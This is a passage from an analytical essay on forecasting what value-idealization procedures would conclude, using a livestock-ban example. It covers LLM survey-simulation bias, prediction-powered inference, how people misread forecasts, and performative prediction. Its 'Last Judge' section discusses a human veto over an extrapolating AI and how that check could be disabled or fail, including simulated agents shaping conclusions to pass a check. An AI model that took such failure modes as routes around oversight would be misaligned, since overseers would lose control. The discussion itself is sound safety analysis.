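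Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that average satisfaction can stay steady while each person's satisfaction changes. When they reanalyzed the survey person by person, they found that respondents' satisfaction changed more than the respondents had predicted. However, they again treated the gap between a person's current rating and a single predicted rating as the amount of change that person expected, so Ellenberg's objection still applies.

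The end-of-history illusion could be real without biasing forecasts of the livestock verdict towards the present. The studies of it measure how much individuals change in any direction, but opposite changes cancel out in the share of participants opposed. Projection bias is the greater worry for a forecast of that share, because it would make the forecaster underestimate a shift of the whole group in one direction.

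### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot evaluate some experiences beforehand. These experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Under standard decision theory, a prospective parent should assign a value to each possible outcome and choose the option with the highest expected value. Paul thinks no one can do this by imagining what parenthood will be like for them, because only having the child would reveal it. The experience may also change the preferences they were using to judge it.

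Paul argues that asking people who already have children won't tell you what parenthood would be like for you, because it gives you only average results. She says that someone who relied on those results alone would be setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal choices of her life.

That answer matters less to a forecaster, who only has to predict what people will say after the experience. Someone without children could correctly predict from surveys how many parents would report regret, without knowing what parenthood is like. Paul's argument is therefore mainly a problem for forecasts based on imagination. For example, the government might ask citizens on a weekend panel what they think they would believe after fifty years of reflection. If that reflection involved experiences unlike any they had had, their answers would be little better than guesses.

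Paul's argument does not show that such guesses would all err in one direction, but Quoidbach and colleagues suggest a reason they might. They propose that when people find a change hard to imagine, they conclude that it is unlikely. If this is right, the participants would tend to predict that their present values would survive, and would be most confident of this when the change was hardest for them to imagine.

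### Hopes and recent trends

Forecasters can also predict too much change, especially change they would welcome. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. They recorded each student's predictions, as well as the student's personality and values at the start and end.

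Students underestimated how much they would change, but overestimated how much they would improve. In the year-long study, the 78 students whose personality scores fell had predicted an average gain of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but declined by 12.3. The 77 whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 and gained 13.1. Overall, the students predicted an average gain of about 5.7 points and gained about 0.3.

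The first result may partly reflect Ellenberg's problem and the inaccuracy of short questionnaires, which can show change where there was none. The second is harder to explain this way, because random errors in the questionnaires should roughly cancel when we average the signed changes. People expected their good qualities to grow and mostly ignored the possibility of decline.

Forecasters can easily expect a value-idealization procedure to endorse their own values, because its purpose is to improve people's values. An animal-rights campaigner may predict a ban because she thinks better-informed people would agree with her, while a farmer may predict for the same reason that they would come to respect good farming. Averaging these two forecasts might cancel some of the error, but averaging the forecasts of 100 campaigners would not, because their errors would lean the same way.

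Extending a recent trend can have a similar effect. In the earlier model of people changing sides each year, the opposed share rises from 30% to 31.8% in the first year. A forecaster who extended that rise in a straight line would predict an impossible 120% after fifty years. Capping the forecast at 100% would still leave it far above the model's result of 69%. The rise slows because fewer supporters remain to be persuaded each year.

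One forecaster might predict 53% because of projection bias and another 100% by extrapolating the trend, and we can't tell from first principles which error is more common. Van Fraassen's reflection principle says that present confidence should match expected future confidence, so if forecasts of the same run keep moving in one direction as evidence comes in, that is a sign of bias. But a forecaster who never changes their mind would pass this test however biased they were.

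### Biases of language models

We know more about how language models err when they stand in for people, because researchers can compare their answers with real surveys. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to play various Americans and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in a major national survey from 2016 to 2020. But its answers varied less than real people's, and the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their answers often differed significantly from those in the survey.

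Simulating too little variation in opinion can bias the forecast of a vote even when the average is right. Suppose people rate their opposition to livestock farming from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 votes for a ban. Both the real and simulated groups average 45, but the standard deviation is 25 in the real group and 10 in the simulated one. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, about 42% of the real group would vote for a ban, compared with 31% of the simulated one. The simulation exaggerates the majority, whichever side it is on. It also leaves out many people with unusual views, whose arguments might have changed the debate. Simulated panels would probably also resemble each other too closely, which would make the procedure's results look more stable than they are.

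The missing variation can include differences within a social group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups and found that models can misrepresent what members of a group think and make them seem too alike. One likely reason for the misrepresentation is that text on the internet rarely records who wrote it, so a model may learn what other people say about farmers along with what farmers say themselves. A simulated debate might then include many farmers who worry about income and none like the one in our example, who fears losing his family's way of life.

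Models can also have skewed opinions. The digital twins, for example, accepted a risky vaccine far more often than the people they represented. Using several models might help if their biases point in different directions, but the errors won't necessarily cancel. In Wali and Tayyab's test, simulated hostility between the parties fell by an average of about 0.7 points across the five models, roughly three times the fall among real voters.

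Peng's tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed that newer models have not clearly solved these problems. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff compared 2,000 American adults with a matched simulated sample and reported that the simulation failed to reproduce people's response patterns on both political and other questions. Their study comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in that result. The more encouraging results from 2026, by Park and colleagues and by Imam, came from models given either long interviews with the people they simulated or real national survey results. Real data from a few people may therefore be the best remedy for bias in these simulations.

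### Correcting a simulation with real panels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a statistical method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. The method uses the measurements to estimate the predictions' average error, then subtracts it.

Suppose the government wants to know what share of weekend citizens' panels would vote to end animal farming. It simulates 1,000 panels, and 70% of them would. It also convenes 100 real panels and simulates those same panels. The simulation says that 72% of the 100 would end animal farming, but only 60% of the real panels do. The simulation is 12 points too high where the government can check it, so the corrected estimate is:

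70 − (72 − 60) = 58%

The same sum can be written as 60 + (70 − 72). Here the government starts with the real result of 60% and lowers it by two points, because the simulation suggests that the 100 panels happened to be slightly more opposed to animal farming than panels in general.

The margin of error depends on how often the simulation and the real panels disagree. If n is the number of real panels and N the number of panels that are only simulated, the 95% margin is:

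1.96 × √(variance of the simulation's error / n + variance of the simulated results / N)

Suppose that in 16 of the 100 panels only the simulated panel votes to end animal farming, and in 4 only the real panel does. The variance of the error is then 0.20 − 0.12², or about 0.186, and the variance of the simulated results is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The margin of error is 8.9 points, so the true share could plausibly be between 49% and 67%. The 100 real panels alone would have given 60% with a margin of 9.6 points.

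The simulations have therefore improved the precision only slightly. Simulating a million panels instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin to 8.4 points, because the first term under the square root would stay the same. Holding 400 real panels instead of 100 would reduce it to about 5.1. The method's main benefit here is to prevent the government from announcing 70%, with a margin of less than 3 points, based on the simulations alone.

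A poor simulation can make the estimate less precise than one based on the real panels alone. If the simulation and the real panels disagreed in 40 cases instead of 20, with the same totals of 72% and 60%, the margin would be 12.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the simulation less weight when it is less informative. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.58, which lowers the estimate by 1.2 points instead of 2 and gives 58.8% with a margin of 8.0.

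The correction also depends on how the government chooses and uses its panels. In the basic version of the method, the real panels must come from the same population as the simulated ones. If only people with strong feelings about animals agreed to give up a weekend, the 12-point gap might not apply to anyone else. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) lists this kind of non-response as a reason to supplement human data with simulations, but prediction-powered inference cannot correct bias in the real data. The developers also must not train the simulation on the same 100 panels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes the errors look too small and the margin too narrow.

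The method corrects the simulation towards what real people conclude after a weekend, which may not be what they would conclude after fifty years. The corrected estimate would be 58% whether 85% or only 20% of full runs would end in a ban. The margin of 8.9 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

The government might simulate all fifty years, find that 75% of runs end in a ban, and subtract the same 12 points to get 63%. But this assumes that the simulation's bias is the same in year fifty as after the first weekend. Researchers could begin to test that assumption by keeping some real panels going for six months. If the gap grew from 12 points to 20, subtracting 12 would be wrong. If it stayed at 12, that would be some evidence for using the same correction a little further ahead, but little evidence of how an argument that first appeared in year thirty would change the gap. To estimate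 the correction for year fifty directly, the government would need completed fifty-year runs with real people.

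## When does an imperfect forecast mislead the people who see it?

Whether an imperfect forecast does harm depends on what its readers do with it. Suppose the government has made the best forecast it can of the livestock verdict and must decide whether to publish it before citizens vote on adopting the simulation. According to premise 4 of the dilemma, the forecast may mislead the people who rely on it, because it may be wrong. But weather forecasts are often wrong too, and most people are better off with them.

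### Why an ideal reasoner never loses by looking

Suppose 10% of procedures are bad, meaning that a design flaw distorts their outputs. A preview designed to detect bad procedures flags 80% of them, but also 30% of the sound ones. Adopting a bad procedure causes a loss of 100 units, and rejecting a sound one causes a loss of 20.

Without the preview, a person loses 10 units on average if she adopts every procedure and 18 if she rejects every procedure, so adopting is better. With the preview, she can adopt only the procedures it doesn't flag. She then loses 100 units on the 2% that are bad but unflagged and 20 units on the 27% that are sound but flagged, or 7.4 on average.

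If rejecting a sound procedure cost 50 units instead of 20, she would do best to adopt flagged procedures too. The preview would then be useless to her, but it would do no harm, because she could ignore it. In general, if s is what the preview reports and a is the action she takes:

Σ P(s) × min_a E[loss of a | s] ≤ min_a E[loss of a]

The left side is her expected loss if she chooses the best action after each possible report, and the right side is her expected loss if she has to choose one action in advance.

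The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it, one source of information is at least as good as another for every ideal reasoner, whatever her starting beliefs and losses, if and only if someone could produce the second source by adding noise to the first. Adding enough noise to a preview to erase all its information is equivalent to having no preview, so any preview is at least as good as none.

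Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank every pair of previews. A second preview might flag only 60% of bad outputs but 5% of sound ones. It is better than the first if rejecting a sound procedure costs 20 units (an average loss of 4.9 instead of 7.4), but worse if it costs 5 (4.2 instead of 3.4). A farmer and a campaigner who disagree about these costs could reasonably want different previews.

The theorem assumes a single person who knows the preview's error rates and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies what happens when one person gathers information and someone else acts on it by a fixed rule. A government that publishes a preview for voters is in the first person's position.

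Suppose a voter loses 100 units by adopting a bad procedure and 50 by rejecting a sound one. He should reject a procedure only if the chance that it is bad is above one-third, but he is nervous and rejects anything above 15%. Without the preview, he puts the chance at 10%, adopts the procedure and loses 10 units on average. With the preview, he correctly raises his estimate to 23% when he sees a flag, so he rejects every flagged procedure. He then has a 27% chance of rejecting a sound procedure and a 2% chance of adopting a bad one, and his average loss rises to 0.27 × 50 + 0.02 × 100, or 15.5 units.

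Iqbal and Rainforth prove exactly when this can happen. Their condition concerns the curve of the voter's expected loss against his estimate of the chance that the output is bad. More information can never hurt him if this curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. An ideal reasoner's curve is always concave. The nervous voter's curve jumps from 15 units to 42.5 when his estimate passes 15%, so an imperfect preview can push him into a serious mistake. A perfect preview would still help him, because he would adopt every sound procedure and reject every bad one.

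### Misreading a preview

Voters may also mistake the share of bad outputs that the preview flags for the chance that a flagged output is bad. Out of 1,000 procedures, 100 have bad outputs, and the preview flags 80 of them, or 80%. It also flags 270 of the 900 procedures with sound outputs, so only 80 of the 350 flagged procedures, or about 23%, have bad outputs.

Experience might not correct this mistake. If voters rejected all 350 flagged procedures, nobody would run them or discover that most were sound. Voters would see outputs only from the other 650, of which 20 are bad, so the preview would seem to work very well.

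Error rates may be hard to establish even for forecasts that people can check. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper in which the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to judge how good the forecasters are. No one has completed a run of an ambitious value-idealization procedure, so there are no results against which to judge forecasts of what one would produce.

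Elections do provide evidence about how people read forecasts. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, described an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 Americans, who read that candidate A shared most of their views. Some saw A's expected share of the vote, some saw A's probability of winning and some saw both. The two kinds of forecast were based on the same simulated polls, so an expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. These are the average answers from people who saw one of those two figures:

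| Forecast shown | Expected share of the vote | Judged likelihood of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability of winning expected a landslide, while people who saw the expected vote share thought the race was much closer to a toss-up than it was. Thirty-eight percent of participants gave the same number for the probability and the share, which suggests that many did not distinguish between them. Adding a margin of error to the expected share made no difference.

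Nate Silver, an election forecaster, objected that the participants were underconfident about A's chances, not overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and saw no evidence for this. But Silver was right about one of the participants' two answers. People who saw an 87% chance of winning put the likelihood at only 69.9%, though they were overconfident about the size of the victory. Research by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, which Gelman also discusses, similarly found that people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%.

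A livestock preview could easily cause the same confusion. Suppose a forecaster expects 54% of participants to oppose raising animals for food, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. There is then about a 91% chance that a majority will oppose it. A farmer who reads "91%" might think that almost everyone who reflects for fifty years turns against his way of life, even though the forecaster expects 46% of them to support it.

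Publishing the expected share could help. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, an experiment on the 2022 French presidential election, found that forecasts of vote shares made people's own predictions of those shares more accurate. But in Westwood's study, such forecasts left people too unsure about who would win. The government should probably publish both numbers and explain the difference, although a third of the participants who saw both gave the same number for each.

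### When everyone makes the same mistake

A preview can also harm a group by making its members' mistakes less independent. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether to adopt a procedure, and each has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, independently of the others. The number of correct votes averages about 601, with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion. This is an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

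Now suppose that everyone follows a preview that is also right 60% of the time. Each voter is as accurate as before, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

This can happen even if only some voters follow the preview. If 200 follow it and the other 801 decide for themselves, the majority is right about 63% of the time. When the preview is wrong, the group needs 501 correct votes from the independent voters, who cast only about 481 on average. With 100 followers, the independent voters can nearly always outvote a wrong preview, and the majority is right more than 99% of the time. With about 166 followers, a sixth of the voters, they have about an even chance of outvoting it.

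A preview that is more accurate than each voter could still make the group less accurate. If a preview is right 90% of the time, a voter who is right 60% of the time has good reason to trust it over their own judgement. But if everyone does so, the majority will be wrong one time in ten, when it would otherwise have been right almost always. The group would do better if people voted on their own judgement and counted the preview as one piece of evidence among many.

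A single forecast can quickly influence many people. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Westwood and colleagues report that Republican odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields briefly jumped. Many bettors seem to have copied the mistake even though their own money was at stake.

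However, the jury theorem makes the case against previews look stronger than it is. Real voters read the same news and share many assumptions, so their mistakes are not independent even without a preview. And if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 independent voters is right less than one time in a thousand, so a preview that is right 60% of the time would be much better. Voters judging an unfamiliar value-idealization procedure might well be right less than half the time, perhaps because most of them dislike it for the same bad reason. A preview would not help much if it contained the same mistake, as one based on a weekend panel might.

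### Correct forecasts that people reject

A preview can be accurate and still lead people to reject a good procedure, because they judge its output by the values they have now. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to an accurate view of America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad to see the end of slavery, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Other Americans would have been horrified to see federal law imposing the end of slavery on every state. He asks whether "the past" should "have a veto over the future".

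In Arbital's example, an AI that extrapolates the values of ancient Greeks shows them a future without glorious deaths in battle. Most people today would say that the Greeks should accept it. But we judge that future by our own values too, and the Greeks might reply that we have lost sight of what makes a life admirable. The example persuades us because we already agree with the future it shows. When people today see a future that horrifies them, they can't tell as easily whether they are wrong to reject it.

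Yudkowsky's claim that something in any good future would horrify us also implies that our horror is weak evidence that a future is bad. If good and bad futures were equally likely to horrify us, our horror would be no evidence at all. Suppose instead that 10% of outputs are bad, and that a viewer recoils from 95% of the bad outputs and 60% of the good ones. Her recoiling from an output then raises the chance that it is bad only from 10% to 15%.

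What horrifies a viewer may be more informative than the horror itself. People in a world without glorious deaths can explain why they no longer want them, but nobody exists in a world of paperclips to defend it. A preview that included people's reasons would help her tell the two worlds apart. But she may be unable to follow some reasons, and a badly designed procedure could also produce people with persuasive ones.

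### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered a compromise between looking at the outcome and not looking. The programmers would appoint a Last Judge, "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", to examine the outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge could prevent a disaster but not ask for changes.

The case for having a judge is strongest when a bad output would be catastrophic. Even the viewer who recoils from 60% of sound outputs could be useful then. If she vetoed everything that made her recoil, she would stop 95 bad outputs and 540 sound ones in every 1,000. That is worthwhile if adopting a bad output does more than about six times as much harm as losing a sound one.

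The argument against looking at the output is that people who see it may be tempted to replace it with one they prefer. Yudkowsky illustrates this with terrorists who are careful enough to build an extrapolating AI and sincerely want it to work. He would rather they imagined the triumph of Islam than discovered that everyone would end up an atheist, which might tempt them to interfere. Arbital calls this a tradeoff between safety and moral hazard. Looking at the output lets programmers find errors, but the temptation to override it undermines the procedure's purpose.

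Limiting the judge to one bit reduces the temptation only if a veto is final. If the programmers could keep revising the procedure until the judge approved, her preferences would gradually shape the result, and any flaws left in the first version she approved would probably be ones she could not see. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if she vetoes, so that she cannot tell the programmers what she saw. It also warns against repeated attempts in a related case, where programmers keep redefining the extrapolation because its answers fail to cohere.

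A tolerant judge would still face very hard decisions. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which infants develop according to their own undeveloped wishes and never become ordinary human beings. The judge would see "weeping and bereft parents" and read sophisticated moral arguments for what had happened to their children. The judge would then have to decide whether to shut the AI down.

Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that such a safeguard does not remove the urgent need to work out what goal an AI should have. The judge he discusses is an idealized version of a person, which the designers would also have to extrapolate, whereas Yudkowsky's is a living person. His simplest objections are that the off switch might fail, reckless people might remove it, or sensible people might disable it. Sensible people might, for example, decide that the judge was malfunctioning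 if it kept rejecting their AI while a rival team was close to launching a worse one.

A judge could also fail when everything worked as designed. Cederborg imagines designers who try to extrapolate a man called Steve but have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is. The result is an intelligent being that knows it did not come from a human and is uncomfortable blocking a human decision, so it approves the AI even though it understands what is wrong with the AI's goal. Neither Steve nor the AI objects, because Steve has not noticed the mistake and the AI has no reason to see its own goal as wrong.

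Most generally, he argues that the judge and the AI's goal may depend on the same false assumption. The judge's check is then weakest where the goal is most likely to be wrong, much as 1,000 extra voters add little if they all follow one preview. A living judge avoids the errors of extrapolation, but she may share the designers' assumptions and is more likely to react like the Greeks.

Cederborg does not oppose having a judge. He compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it offers complete protection. Suppose that 10 of every 100 projects would be disastrous. Without a judge, cautious designers launch only 20 of the 100, chosen at random, which leads to two disasters on average. With a judge, designers launch every project she approves. A judge who misses 10% of the disastrous projects reduces the number of disasters to one, but a judge who misses 30% increases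 it to three.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that seeing a forecast doesn't change the facts it describes. This assumption can fail when people see a forecast of their own behavior, because they may change that behavior in response.

Westwood and colleagues tested how forecasts affect voting in a game with 1,171 people. Each player started with $15, joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote in each of five rounds. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. They saw a forecast before deciding whether to vote. Compared with even odds, a forecast that gave one team a 70% chance of winning reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% chance reduced it by 6.9. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect. People who did well on a test of their understanding of probability reacted much like those who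 did badly, so misreading the forecast was probably not the main cause of the drop in voting.

The players who did not vote may have chosen sensibly. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) warns that participants in some forecasting experiments can do well only by guessing what the researchers have in mind, so a poor result doesn't prove they reasoned badly.

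It is also unclear how much forecasts affect real elections. Urminsky and Shen combined four of their own studies, with 854 participants, and found no significant effect on whether people said they intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues did not find a clear effect on intentions either, but 93% of their participants said they would vote, which left little room for one. Gelman thought a large effect was unlikely, but that a small one could matter in a close race. Lower turnout would change the winner only if it affected one side more than the other, and the game showed no such difference. But in 2016, the websites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, so Democrats may have been more exposed to these forecasts.

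In his 1954 paper "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions", the economist Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can be accurate even if voters react to it, as long as the forecaster knows how they will react and allows for this in advance. Voters may move towards the side the forecast favors, which is a bandwagon effect, or away from it, which is an underdog effect.

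For example, suppose the government chooses fifty years of debate among real people and announces that a share x of them will end up opposed to raising animals for food. The participants resent being told what they will think, so the actual share is:

y = 0.7 − 0.4x

If the forecaster announces 70%, only 42% end up opposed. If she announces 42%, the result is 53.2%. Both announcements predict the wrong side. To be right, she needs a forecast that equals its own result:

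x = 0.7 − 0.4x, so x = 0.5

Only an announcement of 50% comes true.

Simon's argument applies to any reaction without sudden jumps. An announcement of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low, so as the announcement rises gradually from 0% to 100%, it must match the result at least once. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached a similar conclusion about economic forecasts in "The Predictability of Social Events", also published in 1954. They showed that if a forecaster can make a correct prediction in private, a correct public prediction usually exists too, as long as the possible outcomes are bounded and people's reactions change smoothly. But the forecaster must know what those reactions will be.

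The argument fails for yes-or-no forecasts. If people always do the opposite of what the forecaster announces, both "ban" and "no ban" will be wrong, as was every prediction about the contrary program. A forecast stated as a probability may avoid the problem. For example, if announcing a probability p of a ban makes the actual probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is correct, although it doesn't help people guess the verdict.

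A forecast can also make itself true. Suppose people tend to join the majority, so that 70% end up opposed after any forecast of more than 50% opposition, and 30% after any forecast of less. Forecasts of 30% and 70% would both be accurate, so the forecaster would decide the verdict by choosing which to announce. Her record would be perfect, but it wouldn't show what the participants would have concluded without a forecast.

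Juan Perdomo and three colleagues developed a general theory of such effects, mainly for machine learning, in "Performative Prediction" (2020). Traffic predictions, for example, change which roads people take. Perdomo and his colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if it is still the best one after people have reacted to it. In the livestock example, the stable prediction is 50%.

They also studied what happens when a forecaster keeps revising a prediction to fit the latest results. In the livestock example, each revision multiplies the distance from 50% by 0.4, so successive announcements of 70%, 42%, 53.2% and 48.7% approach 50%. If people reacted three times as strongly, each revision would multiply the distance by 1.2. An announcement of 60% would produce a result of 38%, and an announcement of 38% would produce 64.4%. The forecasts would swing further and further from 50%,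 the only accurate forecast. A forecaster could use this method on a single fifty-year debate only if she could revise her announcement during the debate.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable prediction from one that minimizes the forecaster's error after accounting for the prediction's influence on the outcome. The difference matters if forecasters are paid for accuracy. Suppose announcing a 50% chance of a verdict for a ban makes that verdict 50% likely, while announcing 95% makes it 95% likely. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second about 0.05. A forecaster who wanted the lower, better score would have an incentive to push people towards a ban, or towards any other result that was easy to predict.

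### When sealing the procedure helps

Keeping the forecast out of a simulated debate prevents this feedback, but only if the government collects its data and finalizes the procedure before publishing a forecast. Otherwise, people might change their views before the government surveys them, or officials who disliked the forecast might change the code.

The simulated citizens must also have no reason to tailor their verdict to what they guess the government will do with it. Arbital discusses this problem in a proposal to have one extrapolation check another. Extrapolated people who expected the check might adjust their conclusions to pass it, so the proposal first removes any concern they have about passing. This protects the result from strategic behavior, but it also makes the simulated people slightly different from the real ones.

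Coherent extrapolated volition is harder to isolate from the effects of a forecast because the AI is supposed to act on what it learns. If the AI predicted what people would think in a thousand years, its actions would affect the answer. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in 2004 and was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid an infinite loop. Christiano's imaginary deliberation avoids the loop only if the deliberators don't base their conclusions on predictions of what the AI will do.

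Sealing protects the verdict, but a preview can still affect whether the procedure is run. If the preview gives a 90% chance of a ban, farmers may persuade the public to reject the simulation, and nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. The government could reduce this risk by asking citizens to agree to the procedure before it publishes the preview. But the preview could then help citizens avoid a disaster only if they kept the right to withdraw.
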